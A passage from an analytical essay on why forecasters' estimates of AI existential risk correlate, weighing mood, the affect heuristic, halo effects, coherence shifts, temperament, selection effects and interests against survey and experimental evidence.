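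Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favoured a less charitable explanation. They found that the people most convinced of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other people's estimates of AI risk. They thought this fitted people who look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when they can't soon be proved wrong. That would be closer to motivated reasoning than to mood. But someone who expects exponential AI progress would also give modest forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for later, so only the misjudgment of other people's views clearly favours their explanation.

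The tournament rewarded participants for predicting others' answers because payment could not wait until 2100. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The pattern held within both groups. Among the best fifth of superforecasters at this task, the median for AI extinction was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

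People with low estimates may seem better at predicting others' answers because of how the predictions are scored, rather than because good judges of other people are less prone to gloom. Suppose that the typical answer is 0.4% and that everyone assumes others think as they do. Someone who answers 0.01% will misjudge the group by about 0.4 percentage points, and someone who answers 20% by nearly 20. If the scoring penalises errors by their size in percentage points, people with low estimates will look more perceptive on every question. Hadshar also noted that superforecasters did better overall only because they predicted one another more accurately, which might reflect how much time they had spent discussing forecasts together.

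By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared each person's accuracy on these with their long-run estimates of existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the less accurate ones. Tetlock had earlier found little difference in accuracy between the optimists and pessimists he studied.

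Outlook could still distort forecasts despite that result. If very cheerful and very gloomy people were both less accurate than those in between, the two effects would cancel out in the correlation. The 38 questions also covered subjects as different as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and the answers about AI followed a different pattern. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems achieved one of those outcomes, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

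Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, and less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. These weren't necessarily the same experts who answered the AI questions. Still, experts expected faster progress in both AI and clean energy, which makes them look more like believers in technology than pessimists.

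### Ratings of worry and agreement

In surveys of worry, people who are more worried about one danger strongly tend to be more worried about others. But worry depends on how bad an outcome would be and how much the person cares about it, as well as on how likely it seems. A parent may worry more about a child being abducted than about a car crash while knowing that the crash is much more likely.

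*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a survey of 403 people in the United States that the organisation Clearer Thinking conducted in October 2025. Respondents rated 16 concerns, including job losses, low-quality AI content, weaponised drones, superintelligence and the possibility that AI systems might suffer. The scale ran from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Every pair of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation.

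Travis M. presented these as two separate pieces of evidence for an overall level of concern, but they are nearly the same fact. If 16 ratings all correlate at 0.48, the main dimension must account for

(1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16 = 51%

of the variation, whatever produced the correlations. Response style could have contributed a good deal, because all 16 items used the same scale and a high rating always meant more worry.

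The list contained no dangers unrelated to AI, so the result can't show whether the common factor is a general outlook or an attitude to AI. Conservatives were slightly less concerned than others about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), but not about the other 14 items. Specific beliefs therefore also seem to have influenced people's answers, at least on those two subjects.

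Field's survey of AI experts is less vulnerable to response style, because agreement meant worry about AI on some statements and reassurance on others. A habit of agreeing with everything would raise the correlation between two opposed statements, whereas Field's two camps lower it.

Field's diagram of the two camps includes every statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so some of the links may be quite weak. Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety concepts. They may have formed their views without encountering the arguments, or found the subject too unconvincing to study. Either way, the two camps had probably read different things.

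Heninger's spot check, which the AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers made possible, found no such pattern. He looked at three randomly chosen pairs of answers:

- The chance that technological progress would be ten times faster within two years of human-level AI, and the date by which such AI was 50% likely.
- The chance that vastly smarter AI would exist within those two years, and the chance of human-level AI within 20 years.
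- The chance that losing control of human-level AI would cause extinction, and the chance of such AI within ten years.

None of the pairs looked correlated to him, but he only inspected them without calculating correlations. He was unsure whether the researchers were using several detailed models or none.

Even with a proper calculation, these pairs would be a poor test for the influence of mood, because each involves when human-level AI will arrive. Gloom would push people's estimates towards the date they would find worse, which is early for someone who fears AI and late for a researcher who hopes it will cure diseases. In a group that contains both, those shifts could cancel and leave no visible correlation, even if mood had influenced every answer.

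## Experiments on mood, halo effects and the pull toward consistency

Survey respondents' moods, reading and beliefs about AI are already mixed together when they answer. In an experiment, researchers can change one of these for randomly chosen people and see which judgments change. If a sad story raises readers' estimates for dangers it never mentioned, they can't have learned about those dangers from the story.

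### A sad story and unrelated risks

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper report of a tragic event, such as a death, and then estimate how common various risks were. Readers of the report gave higher estimates for many risks and other misfortunes. The increases were no larger for risks similar to the one in the story, though Johnson and Tversky had expected them to be. A happy story lowered estimates about as widely.

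If readers had reasoned from the story, perhaps taking one death in a fire as a reminder that fires are common, their estimates should have risen more for fires than for cancer. An increase for all the risks looks more like an effect of mood. A general outlook would have to affect estimates just as broadly to explain why people who give high estimates for AI also give high ones for nuclear war.

However, a mood shift that affects everyone equally creates no correlation, because it doesn't change how forecasters compare with one another. Mood can make their answers correlate only if they are in different moods when they answer. Carlsmith's total varied partly with his mood, so a survey on a single afternoon would have recorded only one of the totals he might have given. A forecaster who revises six estimates over several weeks is more likely to average out the effects of good and bad days.

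### Fear and anger

Later experiments showed that the particular emotion matters, not just whether a mood is bad. In four studies reported in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (2000), DeSteno, Petty and colleagues found that sad people overestimated the chance of saddening events and angry people overestimated the chance of infuriating ones.

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and avoided gambles, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and sought gambles. The angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Lerner and Keltner's explanation was that angry people tend to feel certain about what has happened and able to do something about it, while fearful people feel neither. The pattern appeared both in people prone to these emotions and in people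 whom the researchers had made afraid or angry.

More than twenty years later, *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans. The theory held up for optimism in general, for positive events and for ambiguous events. It failed for negative events and for the choice between safe and risky options. Chambers (2024), who handled the peer review, summed up the result in the title *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. The steps toward an AI catastrophe are nearly all negative events, for which the theory failed, but they are also highly ambiguous, and the theory did better for ambiguous events.

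The three studies that Lu and colleagues repeated measured people's lasting tendencies to feel fear or anger. They left out the fourth, in which Lerner and Keltner had induced the emotions, because they thought it better suited to a controlled laboratory, so their results can't confirm that fear or anger causes the difference. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, an experiment with photographs, offers some causal support. When the options were described as gains, people who had just seen fearful faces chose the safer option more often, and those who had seen angry faces gambled more. But the experiment measured choices between gambles, and people can avoid a gamble without changing their estimate of the odds.

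The effect of anger on perceived risk also depends on what a person is angry about. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, combined eight experiments with 5,336 participants. Anger about something unrelated lowered people's perception of a risk, while anger about the threat itself raised it. Even when both kinds of emotion changed risk perception in the same direction, emotion about the threat had the larger effect. So a forecaster who is angry with her landlord might give slightly lower estimates for AI risk, while one who is angry with AI companies might give higher ones. A questionnaire that recorded only how angry they felt would miss this difference.

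Even a real effect of emotion on each estimate may produce only a small correlation between estimates. In the one-factor model, if emotion correlates at r with the answers to each of two steps, and nothing else connects them, the answers correlate with each other at r × r. An emotion that correlates at 0.2 with each answer produces a correlation of only 0.04 between them. To explain the average correlation of about 0.30 among Carlsmith's reviewers, an emotion would have to correlate at about 0.55 with every step. To explain the correlation of 0.91 between alignment difficulty and disempowerment, it would have to correlate at about 0.95 with both. The effects of emotion typically found in these experiments are too weak for that, although a settled feeling about AI might have a stronger effect.

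### Liking a technology

A feeling about one subject may explain correlated estimates better than a general mood does. Psychologists call the use of such a feeling as a shortcut the *affect heuristic*. A person asked how dangerous pesticides are may answer based on how much she dislikes them, which is easier than recalling what she knows about toxicology. If she then uses the same feeling to judge how useful they are, her two answers will be linked even though she has never considered how danger and usefulness are related.

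Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this idea in two ways. They wanted to explain why people who think a technology is risky tend to think it has little benefit, when in reality risk and benefit probably go together, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, chemical plants and surfing, on seven-point scales. Half of them answered under a 5.2-second time limit, which should limit analysis and so strengthen the influence of feeling. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across participants, the same kind of correlation that surveys of forecasters measure. It averaged −0.37 among the students with the time limit and −0.12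 among the others. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the limit and +0.07 without it.

A habit of giving high ratings can't explain these figures, because it would make risk and benefit ratings rise together. The evidence that time pressure caused the difference is weaker. The correlations within each student's ratings averaged −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference fell just short of significance even on a one-sided test, which counts only results in the expected direction. On a two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time.

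The second experiment changed what people knew. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then read a short text about each one and rated it again. Each student's texts covered only risks or only benefits, and made them sound either high or low. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described its safety record and the inspectors at every plant, but not how much electricity it supplied. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of the benefit by nearly as much, from 5.25 to 6.02.

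The spillover was real on average, but individual reactions were much less regular. The texts moved the judgment they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgment moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and didn't change in the rest.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how each text changed people's ratings of the quality it didn't mention.

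| Subject of the text | Quality left out | Predicted change | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. After adjusting for people's initial ratings, the "high" and "low" texts differed in effect by 2.56 points on the quality they described and 1.15 points on the other, so the effect on the other quality was about 45% as large. The exception was that people who read that a technology had little use rated its benefits lower but didn't rate it as any more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggested that such texts may arouse little feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very risky.

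Neither experiment established that feeling connects the two ratings. The original researchers didn't measure whether each text changed how much a person liked the technology, or whether that change then affected the other rating. Efendic and colleagues noted that people may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", in which case the two ratings partly measure the same thing. They also measured their American participants' mood on arrival. The link between risk and benefit ratings was somewhat stronger among people in more pleasant moods, but too few participants were in unpleasant moods to show what effect those have.

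Someone who dislikes AI might give high probabilities to all six of Carlsmith's steps but an ordinary one to an asteroid impact, while someone in a generally gloomy mood should give high probabilities to both. So the agreement between experts and superforecasters about natural hazards is little evidence against a halo effect specific to AI.

### Halo effects in ratings of people

Thorndike first described the halo effect in 1920 after studying how army officers rated their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook on hiring, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with his ratings of physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too even to reflect the cadets' actual traits. An officer who had formed a good opinion of a cadet apparently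 rated him higher on intelligence, physique and character alike.

But intelligent cadets may in fact be better leaders. Psychologists later separated *true halo*, the correlation between qualities in the people rated, from *illusory halo*, the correlation the judge adds. If intelligence and leadership truly correlated at 0.40 among the 137 cadets, the judges would have added only part of the 0.58 correlation in their ratings. Nobody had an independent measure of the cadets' leadership, so nobody could work out how much the judges had added.

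This was one reason Kevin Murphy, Robert Jako and Rebecca Anhalt, in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), rejected much of the research on the subject. They doubted that researchers could separate true from illusory halo in most workplaces, and they disputed the assumption that highly correlated ratings are inaccurate. They proposed that researchers stop judging the quality of ratings by how strongly they correlate. A supervisor who scattered her marks at random would lower the correlations but make her ratings worse.

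A similar problem affects forecasters' estimates. Thorndike's correlations came from one judge rating many cadets, whereas those on AI risk come from many forecasters judging the same future. Someone could in principle measure the true correlation between intelligence and leadership among cadets. For the steps of AI risk, the nearest equivalent is the correlation that forecasters' answers would have if they all reasoned well from what they know. That correlation depends on what they have read and which facts they disagree about, so it will differ between panels.

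An experiment can avoid this problem by having everyone rate the same person. For *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a college instructor with a European accent recorded two interviews, acting warm and friendly in one and cold and distant in the other. Of the 118 students who took part, those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His face and accent were the same in both, so the differences in at least those two ratings did not reflect real differences in him.

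The students were also wrong about their own reasoning. They denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their ratings of his features, and some who saw the cold version believed instead that his irritating features had made them dislike him. A forecaster's sincere report that she judged each step on its merits is therefore weak evidence that she did. The comparison with forecasting is imperfect, though, because an accent has no correct degree of appeal. A person may honestly enjoy an accent more in someone she likes, but the chance that AI systems will seek power doesn't depend on how anyone feels about them.

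### Estimates that shift to fit a conclusion

Judgments can also become aligned because people want them to be consistent with each other. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon studied this in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999) with an invented lawsuit. An investor, Smith, had posted on an electronic bulletin board that a software company, Quest, was in trouble. Quest then collapsed and sued him for libel. The dispute involved several separate questions, such as whether the message had caused the collapse and whether a bulletin board was more like a newspaper or a telephone network.

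Students rated their agreement with the arguments before they knew about the case, and again after choosing a verdict. Their second ratings had moved towards the verdict, a change called a *coherence shift*. Students who sided with Quest found most of Quest's arguments stronger than before, including the comparison with a newspaper, and students who sided with Smith moved the opposite way. Ratings that were only loosely related at first became strongly correlated. The students also misremembered their earlier positions as closer to their final ones.

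Holyoak and Simon explained these findings with a model in which beliefs support or conflict with each other. A slight leaning towards one verdict makes the arguments for it seem stronger and those against it seem weaker. This strengthens the leaning, and the process continues until nearly all the beliefs favour the same verdict, so a close case can end up looking easy.

Simon, Chadwick Snow and Stephen Read applied the method to criminal evidence in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (2004). Their participants judged whether a man had stolen money from his employer's safe, using ambiguous items of evidence that were not directly connected. As participants moved toward a verdict, their views of the separate items shifted to fit it.

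Part of that shift may be good reasoning. A fingerprint that makes it likely that the man is guilty also makes it likelier that a witness who picked him out was right, even though the fingerprint and the witness are otherwise unrelated. In this respect guilt resembles a shared driver. The same reasoning doesn't justify a shift in how people compare a bulletin board to a newspaper, because learning that Smith deserved to lose would be no evidence about what bulletin boards are like.

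Estimating the steps of AI risk is more like the newspaper comparison than the witness one. A forecaster's overall conclusion is supposed to come from her six estimates, so if she raises an estimate because it fits her conclusion, she counts the same evidence twice. Suppose Grace's six estimates, in log-odds relative to the average answer for each step, are +2, +1, 0, 0, −1 and +1, for an average of +0.5. She concludes that the danger is fairly high, then rereads the arguments, and her one reassuring answer no longer seems right to her. If she moves each estimate halfway to her own average, they become +1.25, +0.75, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 and +0.75.

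If everyone on a panel moves this way, correlations appear where there were none. Let k be the fraction of the distance that each estimate moves towards a person's own average. If the six estimates were originally unrelated and equally varied, the correlation between any two of them becomes

(1 − (1 − k)²) ÷ (1 + 5(1 − k)²).

Moving each forecaster's answers a quarter of the way toward their own average gives a correlation of 0.11, and moving them halfway gives 0.33, slightly more than the average among Carlsmith's reviewers. These correlations appear even if nobody on the panel is in any particular mood and no fact about the world connects the steps. Gloom would also have raised Grace's average, but consistency leaves it at +0.5 and only brings her answers closer together.

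This model is simpler than the experiments, in which participants had to choose between two verdicts. A forecaster can settle on 20% without feeling pressure to decide whether AI is safe or disastrous. That might weaken the effect, though forecasters who have argued publicly for one side have in a sense given a verdict.

### When one attitude moves alone

Political scientists have looked for similar spillovers between policy attitudes and found less evidence of them. They distinguish *static constraint*, where a person's view on one issue helps to predict their view on another, from *dynamic constraint*, where changing one view changes the other. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2022), Alexander Coppock and Donald Green reported experiments in which randomly chosen people saw persuasive material about one policy. The material changed attitudes to that policy but had little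 effect on attitudes to related issues.

So people can hold correlated views even if changing one doesn't change the others. They may have picked up the views together, from a political party or from friends. Similarly, a forecaster whose six estimates all came from one general attitude could read a convincing paper on alignment, lower her estimate of its difficulty and leave the other five unchanged.

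A small spillover is also easy to miss. If an article moves the target attitude by 0.2 standard deviations and 40% of that change carries over, the related attitude moves by only 0.08 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. This is a reason to distrust small studies that find no spillover, but Coppock and Green's results do rule out the strong spillovers that a tightly connected set of beliefs should produce.

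The students who read about nuclear power showed much more spillover. They were judging two qualities of one technology within minutes, often knowing little about it beforehand, whereas most adults have had years to settle their views on several policies. Carlsmith's steps fall somewhere between these cases. They all concern AI, so one feeling could influence them all, but each also raises its own questions about engineering, business or government.

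### Experts with time to think

Forecasters in surveys of AI risk differ from these participants in several ways, most obviously in how much time they had. Even the unhurried students in Finucane and colleagues' first experiment averaged about 5.5 seconds per risk rating, compared with 4.4 seconds for the hurried ones. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions had far longer, and some wrote out their reasons. If one extra second weakened the link as much as the averages suggest, considered estimates might show hardly any of it, though time pressure may also have affected the students by making them tense.

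More time to think might strengthen coherence shifts, because someone who spends years building a case has many opportunities to reinterpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Correlations caused by coherence shifts should therefore be stronger among people who have thought longest about AI risk, whereas those caused by the affect heuristic should weaken with careful thought. The correlations were stronger among Carlsmith's reviewers than among the superforecasters, which fits coherence shifts better than quick feelings, but it fits a well-developed model of AI just as well.

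Stating a probability does not in itself protect a forecaster from the influence of mood. Johnson and Tversky's readers estimated how often things happen, which has a right answer, and a newspaper story still shifted their estimates. Estimates of AI risk can also shift without relevant information, as they did when members of the public saw the true odds of other rare events, but that experiment changed how people used small numbers, not how they felt about AI. To test for a halo effect, researchers could give forecasters strong evidence about just one of Carlsmith's steps and see whether their estimates for unrelated steps change too.

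Practice with feedback might help, since a weather forecaster who overestimates the chance of rain when she is gloomy will soon see her error. But superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within months or a few years. None of them has learned whether an estimate of human disempowerment was right, so experts get no more correction on those questions than the students did.

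## Temperament, selection and interests

The moods that psychologists induce in experiments soon fade, but a forecaster's temperament, choice of career and financial interests can influence her for years. They could therefore push all six of her estimates in the same direction even if she spent months on them.

### Optimism as a trait

Psychologists often measure dispositional optimism with the Life Orientation Test. The current version, which appears in the University of Miami's *LOT-R (Life Orientation Test-Revised)*, has ten statements that people rate from "I agree a lot" to "I disagree a lot". Three express optimism ("I'm always optimistic about my future"), three express pessimism ("If something can go wrong for me, it will"), and four are unscored fillers, such as "I enjoy my friends a lot".

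Each of the six scored answers is worth 0 to 4 points, with scoring reversed for the pessimistic statements, so totals run from 0 to 24. Someone who agrees strongly with everything gets 12, so a habit of agreeing doesn't make a person look optimistic. Carlsmith's six steps lack this safeguard, because a high probability for any of them raises the estimated risk.

Optimism scores are fairly stable. *Loneliness and Optimism among Polish Nursing Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives the correlations between first and second scores for four groups of students, each retested after a different interval: 0.68 after four months, 0.60 after 12, 0.56 after 24 and 0.79 after 28. With a correlation of 0.60, someone in the more optimistic half of a group has about a 70% chance of still being there a year later.

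The six scored statements are mostly about the respondent's own life, though, and people can expect a good life for themselves in a world they think is in trouble. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that 55% of the 403 Americans in the Clearer Thinking survey were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Of the whole sample, 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. A low score on the Life Orientation Test might therefore do little to raise a person's estimate of human disempowerment.

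Even people's estimates about their own lives don't lean consistently towards good news. *Posttraumatic Growth and Resilience* asked 347 people for the percentage chance of various events in their future, and also gave them an "actual" likelihood for each. On average, their last estimates were more optimistic than the given figures for getting an A in a class (77%, compared with 66%) and a brain tumour (23%, compared with 31%), but more pessimistic for falling in love (82%, compared with 93%).

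Neuroticism, a lasting tendency to feel anxious and upset, is more clearly linked to distress than to forecasts. *How personality traits shape susceptibility to mental distress in times of crisis* followed a representative panel of Americans from 2019 to 2024 and found that neuroticism was the trait most reliably associated with lasting distress during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Neuroticism may also affect judgments of likelihood. *COVID-19-Fear Affects Current Safety Behavior Mediated by Neuroticism* describes research by Qian and Yahara in which more neurotic people thought they were more likely to catch the virus and less likely to survive it. Some of that pessimism could be accurate, because neuroticism also predicts several physical illnesses. A similar link with AI estimates would be harder to justify, because a forecaster's temperament doesn't make AI more dangerous.

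### Personality and fear of AI

In June 2023 Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans about AI and their own personalities. People who were more neurotic or lonelier tended to view AI's large-scale effects less favourably, as Hedrih reported in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026). Guingrich and Graziano's paper, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, describes p(doom) as the probability that AI will take over the world, but participants rated statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", which measure worry rather than probability.

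Findings on other traits are inconsistent. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, less extraverted women were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, but earlier research had suggested that introverts are more forgiving of AI's faults. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) examined people's reluctance to consider gloomy ideas about AI. This reluctance was almost unrelated to their dislike of risk in general, which suggests that some attitudes to AI are specific to AI.

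Matthew Billet and colleagues came closer to finding a general outlook on danger when they surveyed 1,409 American adults for *End of world beliefs are common*. Nearly a third of the participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. Each participant then judged one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). The technological risks included unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near rated the risk they were given as more severe. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that these beliefs predicted responses to risk even after the researchers adjusted for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking.

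Because participants were randomly assigned a risk to judge, this looks like a general outlook. But expecting the end of the world soon may result from people's views on particular risks as much as it shapes them. Someone who has studied nuclear weapons and thinks a war is likely will expect the end sooner for that reason. The participants also rated severity instead of giving probabilities.

One commenter in an online discussion of the 2022 forecasting tournament conjectured that participants worried about AI were more neurotic than the sceptics, and that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The commenter had no personality scores for either group and suggested collecting them. A difference in neuroticism would not easily explain why experts and superforecasters agreed about natural hazards, but openness might, because it could make people more receptive to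 arguments about unprecedented dangers without making them more worried about natural ones such as asteroids.

### Who joins and who stops reading

Answers can also correlate because of who ends up in the group. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% has more reason to take a job in AI safety than someone who puts it at 0.1%, and a sceptic may stop reading about the subject after one unconvincing article.

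Suppose nine people each give a probability of 20%, 50% or 80% for alignment difficulty and for disempowerment, and every combination occurs once. Their answers to the two steps are unrelated, so the correlation is zero. The table shows the product of each person's two answers.

| | Disempowerment 20% | Disempowerment 50% | Disempowerment 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment difficulty 20%** | 4% | 10% | 16% |
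| **Alignment difficulty 50%** | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| **Alignment difficulty 80%** | 16% | 40% | 64% |

If only people whose two estimates multiply to at least 40% join an AI safety group, it has three members. One answered 80% to both steps, and the other two answered 80% to one and 50% to the other. The correlation in the group is −0.5, because anyone who gave 50% to one step needed 80% on the other to get in. A group of sceptics whose estimates multiply to 10% or less also has a correlation of −0.5.

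But a survey that combines the two groups finds a correlation of +0.5, because it leaves out only the three people with middling totals, including the only two who gave 80% to one step and 20% to the other. So the same nine people, with unrelated answers, can produce a negative or a positive correlation depending on who takes part.

Selection can also hide a correlation in the wider population. If three people had answered 80% to both questions and three had answered 20% to both, instead of one each, the correlation in the whole population would be 0.40. Among people with products of at least 40%, it would be −0.25. Real recruitment is much less strict, so its effects are probably smaller. Even so, a weak correlation among AI safety researchers is poor evidence against either a shared driver or a general outlook.

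Carlsmith's nine reviewers may resemble the combined survey. Their totals were very far apart, and if Open Philanthropy invited some of them because they held strong opposing views, that could explain part of the correlation between their answers. Superforecasters qualify by their records on other questions, not by their views on AI, and their answers were almost uncorrelated.

Sceptics who stop reading early cause a different problem if they answer a survey anyway. Someone who lost interest at the step about alignment difficulty may never have thought about disempowerment, and might give it a low probability because the whole subject seems silly to her. Her answers would then look like the product of a general outlook.

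### Whether learning the arguments changes the answers

The least worried experts in Field's survey may never have encountered the arguments for AI risk. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (it refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Similarly, experts familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, were less likely to think future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (29% compared with 41%). If learning one set of arguments changes people's minds about several steps, their answers will correlate even if mood has no effect.

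But worry may also have led people to learn these terms. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the survey's few safety researchers might account for the entire correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample and were much less likely than the others to think the risks overstated. If they were also about 1.9 standard deviations more familiar with the term, the full sample would show a correlation of −0.23 even if familiarity and the belief were uncorrelated within each group. A gap that large is plausible, since 63% of the sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

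Field also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Participants were randomly assigned to read a passage by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, who all warn about advanced technology, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Their concern rose slightly, but the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more between two passages. Reading for a few minutes is also very different from studying for years.

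Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a much larger study of whether warnings about one kind of AI danger affect concern about others. They showed different accounts of AI risk to 10,800 people in three online experiments, according to Neuroscience News. The University of Zurich reports that people remained aware of AI's present-day harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. So a focus on extinction doesn't seem to make people complacent about nearer dangers, but the experiments didn't collect estimates of separate steps.

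The kind of knowledge people have also matters. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew more about safety concepts but somewhat less about statistical machine learning than the other experts. An optimist could therefore argue that pessimists don't understand the systems they fear. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people's self-rated knowledge of AI didn't predict their concern, though only ten of the 403 respondents called themselves experts.

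### Motives on both sides

A person can have something to gain from a conclusion without engaging in motivated reasoning. An executive who expects a disaster but publicly denies it is lying, and an engineer who has never read the case for AI risk is uninformed. Both might give the same low estimate as someone whose reasoning is motivated.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, listed several incentives for pessimism in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Warnings of extinction attract attention, make a company's technology sound powerful to investors, and can persuade governments to burden its competitors with regulation. Most of these are reasons to say AI is dangerous rather than to believe it. But Ng also described people who began with mild warnings, enjoyed the praise, became more alarmist and then felt they had to stay consistent. They might come to believe every step of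 the argument.

People who work on AI risk may have other reasons to stay pessimistic, such as a sense of mission or loyalty to friends who share their views. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts responded to the suggestion that her group's ties to effective altruism bias its work. She said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and didn't know what all her colleagues believed about the risk.

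Optimists have at least as much to gain. An engineer at an AI company might lose a high salary and valuable shares if governments halted development, and she may enjoy building the technology. Her employer's interests are less clear. According to Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of dwelling on the harms their models will cause while acting powerless to prevent them. If fear helps to sell AI, loyalty to an AI company could push estimates of risk up or down.

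Ng admitted that it is hard to guess any particular person's motives and said he preferred to argue about policies. He also declared his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI.

### What toxicologists' employers predicted

Chemical safety provides better data on interests, because toxicologists in companies, universities and government judge the same kinds of evidence. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology in the United States for *Intuitive Toxicology* and found an "affiliation bias", in which toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than the others did. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) put similar questions to the British Toxicology Society for *Evaluating Chemical Risks* and received 312 replies. The table shows how many toxicologists agreed with two statements about animal tests.

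| Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, it will do so in humans (US) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| The same statement (Britain) | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (Britain) | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

The industry toxicologists seem to trust animal tests until the tests find harm, as one would expect if they were protecting their employers' products. But British government toxicologists, who had no products to sell, showed almost the same pattern. There was also a scientific reason to doubt findings of harm in particular. Of all the British respondents, 85.5% thought animal studies exaggerate the risk of cancer because some effects occur only at high doses. The gap between British industry and university toxicologists on the first statement was also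 small enough that chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in six.

The British toxicologists also rated 29 hazards. Academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than those in industry to see at least a moderate risk in workplace chemicals and prescription drugs, which fits their employers' interests. The gap was also over 15 points for alcohol and suntanning, in which the industry employers presumably had less of a stake.

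Women rated 27 of the 29 hazards as riskier than men did, and they made up 38.1% of the academics but 22.9% of the industry respondents. This difference explains little of the gap between the two groups. Even if women were 30 percentage points more likely than men to see a moderate risk, their larger share among academics would account for less than five points. People who tend to see danger may also be less inclined to join a chemical company, in which case temperament would explain some of what looks like self-interest. Slovic and colleagues said further research was needed to separate the causes.

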